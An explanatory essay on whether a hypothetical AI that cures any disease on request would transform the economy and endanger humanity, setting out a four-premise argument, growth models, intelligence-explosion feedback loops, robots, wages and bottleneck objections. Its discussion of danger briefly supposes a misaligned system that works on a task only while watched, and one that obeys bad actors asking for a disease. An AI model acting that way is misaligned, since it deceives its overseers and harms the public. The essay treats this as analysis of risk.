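# Would a General AI That Cures Disease on Request Transform the Economy and Endanger Humanity?

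## The question and the argument behind it

A disease-curing system is a hypothetical AI system that delivers a working treatment for any disease someone asks it to cure. Nobody has built one, but the heads of several large AI companies predict that their work will lead to cures for cancer, and sometimes predict cures for all disease. People disagree about what other effects such a system would have. Some hold that a machine able to cure any disease on request could do most human intellectual work, so it would transform the world economy and might endanger humanity. Others hold that it would only cure diseases, because that is what people would ask of it.

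The best-known source of the promise is Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize for work on predicting the shapes of proteins. In an April 2025 interview, reported in CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he said that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He said that designing one drug now takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the years to months or even weeks. Two days later he wrote more cautiously that AI might "perhaps one day even solve all disease", in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* (2025). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten. He has since conceded in a post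 that the industry has yet to deliver. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes the post and notes that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market.

In June 2026 the journalist Jerusalem Demsas (2026) asked in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* whether an AI powerful enough to cure cancer would be one "we would even want to live alongside". She finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction less convincing than her colleague Kelsey Piper does. But she thinks AI carries greater risks than any other technology, including to labour markets and education, so the rewards need to be large. Piper doubts that AI will deliver the cure. She argues that language models do well on tasks where someone can check the answer, and that cancer research is full of tasks that don't meet this condition.

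Demsas also noticed that the people who promise cures have different machines in mind. Hassabis has pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-shape predictor, as a way to speed up drug discovery. Greg Brockman of OpenAI shared the story of a man who used ChatGPT to find the people and techniques to make a personalised vaccine for his dog's cancer. Amodei envisions AI models that train better models until one of them can solve more or less everything. Only Amodei's machine looks much like a disease-curing system. It is also the one that frightens people, and this is not a coincidence.

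The answer matters for policy now, before anyone has built such an AI. Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* describes the argument company executives rely on: if AI will cure cancer, anyone who slows it down, even because of serious risks, is in effect letting people die.

### A cure for pancreatic cancer

Suppose the request is for a cure for pancreatic cancer. A recent drug illustrates the work needed to get from such a request to a treated patient. On 26 August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved daraxonrasib, a daily pill for adults whose pancreatic cancer has spread and who have already had treatment or cannot take combinations of several drugs. Developing such a drug involves roughly the following steps.

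1. Researchers work out what drives the disease. More than 90% of tumours of the commonest type carry mutations in a family of proteins called RAS, according to NDTV's *New Landmark Drug Nearly Doubles Survival In Advanced Pancreatic Cancer, FDA Approves* (2026). RAS proteins work as switches for cell growth, and the mutations can leave them stuck on.
2. Chemists find a substance that acts on the target. With RAS this was a major difficulty for decades.
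3. Laboratories test the substance in cells and animals. Cells divide at their own pace and mice need time to breed, as Transformer points out, and tissue grown in a dish hardly captures the complexity of a living body.
4. Doctors give it to a first group of patients to learn about its safety. In the early trials of daraxonrasib, 96% of participants had side effects from the drug, and 30% had severe ones.
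5. A larger trial compares it with the existing treatment. FDA (2026) reports that among 500 patients, median survival was 13.2 months on the new drug and 6.7 months on standard chemotherapy.
6. A regulator examines the evidence and decides.
7. Factories make the drug, doctors prescribe it and somebody pays. This last stretch can fail even when the science has succeeded. The notes to Demsas's article give the example of hepatitis C, where the drugs cure about 95% of the patients who take them and two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment.

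One of the researchers behind the trials called the result the biggest breakthrough in pancreatic cancer in 50 years. The treatment still adds only about half a year to median survival, and a disease-curing system would have to do far better. How much better depends on what "cure" means. It could mean that the cancer can never come back. Epidemiologists often use a weaker standard, called a statistical cure, which is met when, after five years, people who had the disease survive as well as everybody else. Even this is well beyond what doctors can now offer most people with advanced pancreatic cancer.

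The word "delivers" is also somewhat vague. At one extreme, the system prints the recipe for a molecule and people do everything else. For the recipe to be reliable, the system would have to predict the trial results accurately. A commenter under *The costs of caution*, an essay on the harm of delaying AI, imagines very reliable ways to verify that a drug works without human trials. At the other extreme, the system runs the whole project, ordering materials, directing laboratories, recruiting hospitals and filing the application. Both versions meet the definition, though they would be very different systems to have in the world.

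Researchers distinguish between tools and agents. A tool is an AI system that returns an answer or a plan and leaves action to people, and some researchers have proposed building advanced AI only in this form. An agent takes actions itself, over many steps, to reach a goal. AI systems also differ in breadth. A narrow system can do one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, which is what AlphaFold does. A general system can do the intellectual work of skilled humans in most fields, which is roughly what people in the industry mean by "artificial general intelligence". Either kind can be a tool or an agent. For example, AlphaFold is a narrow tool, while a program that trades shares by itself is a narrow agent.

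### The argument in four premises

Different writers supply different parts of the argument that a disease-curing system would change everything. Put together, it goes like this:

Premise 1: Curing any disease on request takes the whole range of research work.

Premise 2: A system that can do the whole range of research work can do human intellectual labour in general. (It is a general system.)

Premise 3: Cheap intellectual labour that anyone can copy transforms the economy.

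Premise 4: A system with such abilities could threaten humanity.

Conclusion: A disease-curing system would transform the economy and could threaten humanity.

Premise 1 depends heavily on the word "any". Some diseases, such as sickle cell anaemia, result from a single molecular fault, and a machine that could cure only those might be quite limited. But "cancer" is a name for more than 200 diseases, and the cure for one might be a small molecule while the cure for another is a living cell. A system that can cure whatever disease a person names therefore cannot rely on a single method.

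Premise 2 draws on the list of work above. Much of that work is reading, planning, writing code, weighing doubtful evidence and persuading other people to cooperate, which is also much of what engineers, lawyers and managers do. Premise 3 relies on the fact that a trained system is software, so its owner can run as many copies as there are computers to run them. A human oncologist takes decades to educate and can be in only one place at a time. Hassabis expects effects on this scale. At an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported, he said general AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. In support of Premise 4, Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that humanity has few things that could end civilisation if they "tried", so anyone about to create one should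 ask why it would *not* be dangerous.

The claim that the system would transform the economy depends on Premises 1, 2 and 3, while the claim that it would endanger humanity depends on Premises 1, 2 and 4. So a person can consistently believe that the system would transform the economy and be safe, or that it would become lethal long before it measurably affected economic growth.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that curing disease on request requires general intelligence. This is also easy to confuse with the converse claim, that general intelligence would be enough to cure disease. DeepMind's mission is an example of the converse claim. Hassabis restated it as "solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else" in an interview that Lichtenberg (2026) covered for *Fortune*. One claim can be true without the other, just as a car is enough to get across town but isn't required,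 because a bicycle would also work.

Critics of the companies often challenge the promise of cures instead. Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist, argues in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than any shortage of intelligence does. If she is right, a disease-curing system may be a long way off, or may need much more than a capable model. This is a strong objection to the promise, but it mostly doesn't affect the argument, which concerns what would follow *if* such a system existed.

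### The reply: a request goes in and a cure comes out

The counterargument is that an AI that people ask for cures would supply them and have no further effects, however clever it may be. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes the reasoning behind this view in order to answer it. On this reasoning, AI models are tools that do nothing until humans tell them to, and whatever purposes they seem to have came from their developers.

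The reply can mean two things, and each needs a different defence. Someone might mean that the disease-curing system would be narrow, like a much larger AlphaFold that could do nothing else. This denies that Premises 1 and 2 are both true. Or someone might grant that the system could do nearly any intellectual work but insist that it would do only the work people gave it. This attacks Premise 4 but does little to weaken Premise 3, because people could ask an obedient system to do their accounts, design their bridges and argue their lawsuits, and they would have strong commercial reasons to do so.

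### What would count as transformation, and as danger

Economic transformation here means a lasting rise in the growth rate, or a lasting fall in the need for human labour, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger. If any economic change counted, the conclusion would be true but uninteresting, since even a single drug, daraxonrasib, will change what hospitals buy and how long some patients can go on working. A world without cancer would be far better, but its economy might not be transformed in this sense.

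"Danger" needs even more careful definition, because people who argue about it often have different events in mind. The first kind is accidental. The system does as asked, but its cure for pancreatic cancer destroys the liver ten years later, after the trials have ended. The second kind comes from the system's own aims. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from what its developers or users intend, and a misaligned system might work on the cancer only while somebody was watching. The third kind comes from the aims of its users, since a person who can ask for the cure to a disease may also be able to ask for a disease. In the CBS interview, Hassabis named two of these worries, bad actors and the difficulty of controlling systems as they become more autonomous. Perfect obedience would remove the danger from the system's own aims but not the danger from bad actors,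 because the system would obey them too.

Premise 4 concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A faulty drug that killed a thousand patients would be a disaster, but the harm would be too small to count as existential.

### Three meanings of "necessarily"

People who accept the argument tend to say that the consequences would *necessarily* follow, and people who reject it tend to deny this. Often they are not contradicting each other, because "necessarily" can mean at least three things.

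On the logical reading, there is no conceivable case in which a disease-curing system exists and the consequences fail to appear. The argument fails on this reading, and one odd example is enough to sink it. Imagine a sealed box that contains a finished list of every disease with a recipe for a working treatment beside each name. Type in "pancreatic cancer" and the box prints the recipe. The box cures disease on request, and it could not write a letter. (One might object that a list is no AI system, but nothing in logic prevents an AI system from being just as limited as the box.)

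On the practical reading, the consequences follow given how economies and AI training work. The box is a weak counterexample here, because someone would first have had to do all the research behind its list. Developers get capable systems by training them, and training also produces skills that the developers did not have in mind. Hassabis told CBS that his company does not program in what its systems pick up from data, and that new capabilities can emerge along the way. A company that owned a general system would also lose a great deal of money by renting it out for medicine alone. A sceptic who wants to defeat the argument on this reading has to describe a limited disease-curing system that someone could build, or explain why a general one would stay confined to medicine.

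Under the probable reading, the question is only whether the consequences are likely. Modest doubts about each premise can then add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. For illustration, suppose a person gives Premise 1 a probability of 0.8, Premise 2 a probability of 0.8 if Premise 1 holds, and Premise 3 a probability of 0.8 if both hold. The probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so someone fairly confident of every step should regard the economic conclusion as about as likely as not.

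The conclusion's two claims also require different levels of probability. If the system had only a one-in-twenty chance of transforming the economy, the claim that it *would* do so would be wrong in any ordinary sense. But a one-in-twenty chance of extinction would be enough to make it true that the system *could* threaten humanity.

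## The case that machine intellectual labour would transform the economy

If Premises 1 and 2 are right, a system that can cure diseases is also a general system, so its skills are not limited to medicine. Its owner could ask it for a faster computer chip, which also takes reading, design, simulation and testing. A firm could ask it to write a supply contract or plan next year's production, both of which are probably easier than curing cancer. Copies of it could serve a thousand firms on the same day.

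Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from a few percent of extra output over a decade to explosive growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, trace most of this gap to different assumptions. The high forecasts assume that general AI arrives and replaces human labour, while the low ones assume small gains from models like those of recent years. Anyone who accepts that a disease-curing system exists and is general has therefore accepted the main assumption behind the high forecasts.

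### Automating science

The argument may not even require general intelligence. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky imagines a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" (PASTA), which is AI that can do essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology. It would not need to be good at unrelated work, such as running a restaurant. PASTA could be a single system or a collection, with some AIs writing papers, others checking them for errors and "manager" AIs handing out the work.

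Karnofsky argues that the number of human researchers limits how fast new ideas appear, and the human population grows only so fast. Computers help, but they cannot yet do everything needed to produce new ideas and get themselves copied more efficiently. PASTA would remove this limit. Some of its ideas would be cheaper ways to make and run PASTA systems, the extra systems would produce more ideas, and so on. Karnofsky thinks the systems might also redesign themselves to become cleverer, but his argument doesn't depend on this. Systems that were merely as good as humans at making more PASTA systems could be enough for an explosion in science.

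Much depends on whether AI can do all the steps in the loop. If people still had to do one essential step in twenty, the loop would run at their speed. This is the problem of weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks the vast majority of these links must be removed before growth accelerates. Partial automation can have little effect on growth. In the mildest of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

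A disease-curing system would be something like PASTA for medicine, and the argument needs it to work on chips, power stations and factories as well. There is some reason to expect that it would. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, name drug development as a field where slow and expensive experiments would hold AI back. They expect faster gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. A system that delivers working drugs has already managed one of the hard cases. (Unless it is slow. A system that takes 15 years over each cure still cures disease on request, but a chip designer that worked at this pace would have no customers.)

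AI scientists that match human ones but cost ten times as much to run would change the economy very little, and Karnofsky's definition doesn't rule them out.

### Growth when machines do the labour

The short algebraic derivation below shows how much depends on cost. It follows the simplest model in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the field by Trammell and Korinek (2023).

1. Today, output (*Y*) comes from capital (*K*), which means machines, buildings and computers, together with human labour (*L*). If both double, output doubles. If only the machines double, output less than doubles, because there is nobody to run the extra ones.
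2. Each year people save and invest a share *s* of output, and a share *d* of the existing capital wears out. So capital changes by *sY* − *dK*. Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate of capital, which is *s*(*Y*/*K*) − *d*.
3. With a fixed workforce, *Y*/*K* falls as machines pile up. Eventually new investment only replaces what wears out, and growth stops. Rich countries have escaped this because technology has made each worker more productive, by about 2% a year.
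4. Now let machines do the labour. The workforce is then a kind of capital, so the economy can build more of everything it needs. If all the machines double, output doubles too. *Y*/*K* no longer falls, and we can treat it as a constant, *A*.
5. Capital and output therefore both grow at the rate *sA* − *d*. In words, growth equals the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation.

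If machines replaced every worker in the world, the economy might still grow only about as fast as it did before. With a saving rate of 25%, depreciation of 5%, and three dollars' worth of machines making one dollar's worth of goods a year, which is roughly the ratio in rich countries now, growth would be 0.25 × ⅓ − 0.05, or about 3% a year.

If output per unit of capital is one, growth is 0.25 × 1 − 0.05, or 20% a year, and the economy doubles in just under four years. Growth of 30%, the usual mark for explosive growth, needs a ratio of 1.4. Machines that can replace workers must also be cheap enough for the economy to grow. If a machine worker costs a million dollars and does $100,000 worth of work a year, the ratio is one tenth and the formula gives −2.5%, so an economy that relied on such machines would shrink.

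The saving rate could change, but Trammell and Korinek note that automation moves income from people who live on wages to people who live on capital, who currently save more. They also show that if *A* keeps rising, the economy would grow faster every year, and that under standard assumptions about how people weigh the present against the future, people would not cut their saving fast enough to prevent this. In their example, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

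The fixed supply of natural resources such as land seems a stronger objection, but Trammell and Korinek reply that payments for natural resources make up less than 5% of income, a share that is not noticeably rising. If the share stays at 5% and technology improves by 1% a year, growth in their model settles at 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when machines still need human workers. If production instead needed a fixed amount of some resource that had no substitute, growth would eventually stop. They think this limit is far off, because humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface.

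Step 4 assumed that machines took over *all* labour, including the work of plumbers and nurses, but a disease-curing system supplies only intellectual labour. The argument therefore applies to such a system only if its ideas raise *A* or lead to machines that can do the manual work as well.

### Whether ideas can feed on themselves

Technology might rise faster and faster if AI did the research. Whether it would depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation for this:

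growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β is above zero because people tend to find the easy ideas first. For the economy as a whole, λ is taken to be 0.75 and β to be 2.4, based on earlier research.

Suppose that every doubling of technology also doubled the number of automated researchers. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, doubling research effort eventually raises technology by a factor of 2^(0.75/2.4), or about 1.24. The next round brings 24% more researchers, the one after it brings about 7% more, and the feedback fades. For growth to accelerate, λ/β must be greater than 1, which means that doubling research effort must more than double technology.

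The economy as a whole is well short of this, which helps explain why Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone may not transform growth, while automating production would under almost any standard assumptions. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) model automation in both research and production. According to Ruan's (2026) summary in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, they find that the effect on growth depends on how well machines substitute for people, on bottlenecks and on how research turns effort into ideas.

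AI software may be an exception. When AI systems do the research, an improvement that halves the computing power they need also doubles the number of copies that the same chips can run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put the ratio above 1. The first systems able to fully automate AI development might then produce much better ones within months, without new chips.

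Researchers also need chips for experiments, however. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra thinking can replace those chips. They used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. If it is above 1, the condition in the previous paragraphs applies. If it is below 1, a shortage of chips limits what additional AI researchers can achieve, and an explosion would require existing ideas to help produce new ones so strongly that human researchers alone could have set it off. One model gave an estimate of 2.58. The other, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems, gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, and they treat it as roughly zero. The study does not settle the question, because it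 has 27 observations and its two models give opposite answers.

Another doubt is whether more researchers can make up for less able ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the usual model oddly implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is a good objection to copying mediocre AI researchers, but it is weaker against a disease-curing system, since every copy could cure pancreatic cancer.

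Economic growth can reinforce even a weak research loop, because higher output pays for more research and more chips, which raise output again. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the economy as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields leads to a "singularity" within six years.

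A singularity in such a model is the date at which a quantity becomes infinite, so the six years isn't a literal forecast. The 5% is more interesting because, if the model is roughly right, a system could set off explosive growth while people still did most research outside software. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough, but the result depends heavily on that condition.

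### How strong the loop is now

Feedback of this sort isn't new. Better computer chips run better chip-design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, but chip design has not exploded. The effect depends on how strong the feedback is, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate for AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

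They measure AI models' capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI. On their figures, both research effort and the efficiency of AI software have been tripling each year, so a given percentage increase in effort brings about the same percentage increase in efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

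The actual figure seems to be lower. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At this rate, each round of the loop passes on a little over half of the boost it received, so the acceleration fades. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

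All of this rests on thin data. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from people's own impressions, and a lower figure would make the loop even weaker. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful. They cite a test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models of the year before. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over this period, but it seems to be getting stronger, and nobody can say with much confidence when or whether it will sustain itself.

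The paper also distinguishes narrow from broad abilities. AI might improve quickly at work that a computer can check, including improving its own software, but slowly at messier work. Progress in AI software would then accelerate without speeding up the rest of the economy. This is a serious reason to doubt that AI in general would transform the economy. But a system that cures disease on request would, by definition, be good at some of the messiest work there is, so the main doubt in its case is whether anyone will build it.

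The argument can hold even if the loop is weak. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Effort would have to jump about 21-fold immediately to make progress ten times faster, then grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace as ideas got harder to find. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so people alone could not achieve this.

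They expect AI to manage it easily. Even their conservative scenario, which has no software feedback loop, has AI research effort growing fivefold each year once it matches the human total, or about ten-million-fold over ten years. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the required increase from 600-fold to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a wide margin. But that margin depends heavily on the growth rate, because growth compounds. If effort grew two and a half times a year instead of five, the total increase after ten years would be about 9,500-fold, slightly below what they require. The scenario is also conservative only by their standards, since it still has AI software becoming 10,000 times more efficient in a decade.

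### Why robots matter

Better designs still have to be built. Today a factory owner who keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to operate and repair them, which is why the stock of machines has never exploded. If robots could do the manual work under AI direction, they could dig up the materials, make the parts, assemble more robots and build new factories and power plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an industrial explosion. Such robots would satisfy the assumption in step 4 of the growth derivation that machines can replace physical as well as intellectual labour.

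Their estimate for factories starts from current construction times. An advanced factory or a power plant usually takes one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in ten months. If automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three quarters of them are used for this, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

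Their estimate for robots starts from wages. A robot can work nearly around the clock, about five times as many hours as an employee. If the employee earns $50,000 a year, the robot does $250,000 worth of work. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000, and upkeep might be $25,000 a year. Such a robot pays for itself in less than six months, so if owners reinvested all the earnings, the number of robots could double about twice a year.

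The growth formula can also be applied to these figures. Output per unit of capital would be 2.5, and if the upkeep counts as depreciation, the depreciation rate is 25%. With a saving rate of 25%, growth would be 0.25 × 2.5 − 0.25, or about 37% a year. This is probably too high. The $250,000 is what the work would earn at today's wages, and adding a billion robots to the workforce would lower wages unless tools, buildings and raw materials increased along with them. The calculation also leaves out the factories in which the robots work.

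Robots could become much cheaper, however. The price of solar panels has dropped by about 20% with each doubling of the total number made. If robot prices followed the same pattern until factories made a billion robots a year, a $100,000 robot would cost about $2,500.

The larger problem is that robots are not good enough yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. They think controlling robots is mainly a software problem, which a great deal of AI research would help to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the industrial explosion to begin fairly gradually, because people would have to build the first good robots. Until then, a disease-curing system could design factories but would still need people to build them.

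### Wages and labour's share

Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. In the simplest model of full automation, it falls towards zero because the output of machines keeps growing while the amount of human work stays the same. Wages can still rise if output grows enough. If labour's share fell from 60% to 6% while output grew 20-fold, the average wage would double, but it would halve if output grew only fivefold.

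Economists disagree about whether general AI would raise or lower wages. Korinek and Suh (2024) set out scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to general AI, and Restrepo (2025) studies work and growth once machines can do most of the tasks in production, according to Ruan's survey. Trammell and Korinek explain what could push wages up or down.

They compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If newcomers have the same mix of skills as the locals, wages return to their earlier level once the country has built enough workplaces for everybody. If their skills are different, the two groups gain by trading with each other. Workers who do what the newcomers do best lose out, but the locals' total wages go up. By this comparison, robots that are even slightly worse than people at some kinds of work could make human workers richer.

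But robots also draw investment away from the equipment people use. An investor can spend money on a better tractor for a farmer or on a robot that needs no farmer. As robots improve, more of the money goes to robots, which leaves people with fewer tools to make their work productive. Wages then fall if robots improve much faster than the productivity of people working with their equipment. Trammell and Korinek are also more pessimistic about wages where land is scarce. Once a machine can do a job as well as a person, no employer will pay the person more than the machine costs. The cheap machines that made growth explosive in the formula therefore also keep pay low for any work they can do.

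Some work may escape the ceiling because customers want a human to do it. Korinek's suggestions, which the review reports, include childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. The review also notes that people still spend money on horses and sailing boats, long after engines took over most of what they were for. (Whether this is a comforting comparison depends on how one feels about being the horse.)

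A disease-curing system without good robots would affect occupations unevenly. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect that a shortage of robots could favour manual workers over knowledge workers for a while. Electricians who wire data centres might do well while oncologists and lawyers did badly. In the longer run, they argue, thinking becomes so abundant that computers and robots are the scarce input, and their owners' share of income rises towards 100%.

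Ownership of this kind of capital is very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues quote US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. They conclude that the most reliable remedy would be to tax capital to pay everyone an income, or to give everyone a stake in the capital itself. Without such a policy, most people would own little of the capital that produced the income, and they would also have lost the influence that comes from doing work others need.

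## The case that bottlenecks would keep economic change slow

A disease-curing system would take over only intellectual work, and many economists expect the remaining work to hold output back for decades. They most often cite computers as a precedent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and the arrival of electric light, antibiotics, aircraft and the internet did not visibly change that long-run rate.

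Perhaps growth would have slowed without earlier great ideas, and AI will be the latest to keep it at 2% for a while longer. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible, but he puts more weight on weak links, the parts that can hold back a whole system however good the rest is. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because its rubber seals had gone brittle in the cold, and better engines would not have saved it. Similarly, ordinary builders may limit an economy's output even if its software is superb.

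### Production as a set of tasks

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) turn this idea into a model of the US economy. Output comes from a large number of tasks, such as tilling soil, fitting tyres or managing a factory. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The list of tasks never changes. When a tractor replaces an ox, the soil still has to be tilled, but the method is new.

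Within a task, then, a machine can replace a person completely. Between tasks, replacement is hard, because no quantity of tyres makes up for a missing engine. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how hard it is. If the tasks are equally important, total output *Y* depends on the output of each task as follows:

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

For example, if there are two tasks and σ is one half, the formula becomes 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂. If each task produces 2 units, total output is 1. If a machine then raises the first task from 2 units to 20, total output rises to about 1.8. Even if the first task produces a billion units, total output stays just under 2, and it can't reach 2 unless the second task also improves.

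Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. These studies mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, which are upper limits on σ because a real firm can also change which tasks it automates. Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. One would expect this fall if σ is below 1, because an input then earns a smaller share as it becomes cheap and abundant.

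The exact value is less certain. Korinek, Jones and their colleagues use 0.5 and note that estimates fall both below and above one.

### What a free task is worth

The model gives a simple formula for the gain from making a task free. Suppose the task accounts for a share *s* of all costs.

1. Write *r* for (σ−1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. Then *Y*^*r* is a sum, with one part from the task in question and another part from all the other tasks.
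2. In a competitive market, the task's share of costs equals its share of this sum. The other tasks therefore contribute (1−*s*)*Y*^*r*.
3. Now make the task free, so that its output grows without limit. A huge number raised to a negative power is practically zero, so the task's part of the sum disappears.
4. This leaves (new *Y*)^*r* = (1−*s*)*Y*^*r*. Output has therefore risen by the factor (1−*s*)^(1/*r*), which is the same as (1−*s*)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

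When σ is one half, the factor is 1/(1−*s*). Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Intellectual tasks make up a much larger share. If they account for 40% of costs (a round number for illustration), making them all free would multiply output by 1/0.6, a gain of about 67%.

The answer depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity σ | Gain from free software (2% of costs) | Gain from free intellectual tasks (40% of costs) |
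|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 363% |

Jones and Tonetti themselves put intellectual work at a third of GDP and, with σ at 0.3, get a gain of a little under a fifth. In the later article that Conversable Economist summarises, Jones gets a 19% gain from replacing all intellectual labour, even though he assumes it makes up half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives 19% when σ is 0.2.

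All of these gains happen once. Spread over ten years, a 67% gain would add about five percentage points to annual growth, which would then return to its earlier rate. This would be a remarkable decade, but economic transformation would require a *lasting* rise in growth. Free intellectual labour could still be transformative if it permanently left the people it displaced with nothing else useful to do.

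The formula leaves out something large. It holds everything else fixed, so it assumes that the lawyers and programmers whose work has become free stop working, and that none of them becomes a nurse or an electrician. Suppose that all the workers and equipment from the free tasks moved to the remaining ones and were as productive as those already there. With a 40% share, each remaining task would have two-thirds more of everything, and output would be 1.67 × 1.67, or about 2.8 times what it was. A 55-year-old tax lawyer is unlikely to become a good electrician within a year, so the truth is presumably somewhere between these two cases.

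Korinek and colleagues model the job changes up to 2030, assuming no progress in robotics. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's intellectual work by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher than it would be without AI and is growing at 15% a year, while nearly one in five intellectual workers is unemployed. Wages in intellectual occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and all other wages are 34% higher. They attach no probability to this scenario, but it shows that weak links are compatible with a few years of very fast growth, as long as AI spreads quickly enough.

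### Where past growth came from

To find out how fast weak links disappear, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate, decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over a little under 2% of the tasks that people still did.

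Handing a task to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people mostly don't. A graduate today, for example, is probably not much better at inverting a matrix without a computer than a graduate was in 1950. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

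Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. They find that at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. This suggests that AI would bring little benefit by doing already automated tasks a thousand times better, and that most of the benefit would come from machines taking on tasks that people still do.

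The general lesson seems sound, but the numbers are shaky. They depend on ChatGPT's estimates of how far firms had automated work in years such as 1957. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is also a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn on its cover that the numbers may change.

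### Two futures

In the second half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti use their model to project the future. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run this loop at two speeds. The results here are from the March 2026 version, the latest full text.

In the slow scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant 2% growth.

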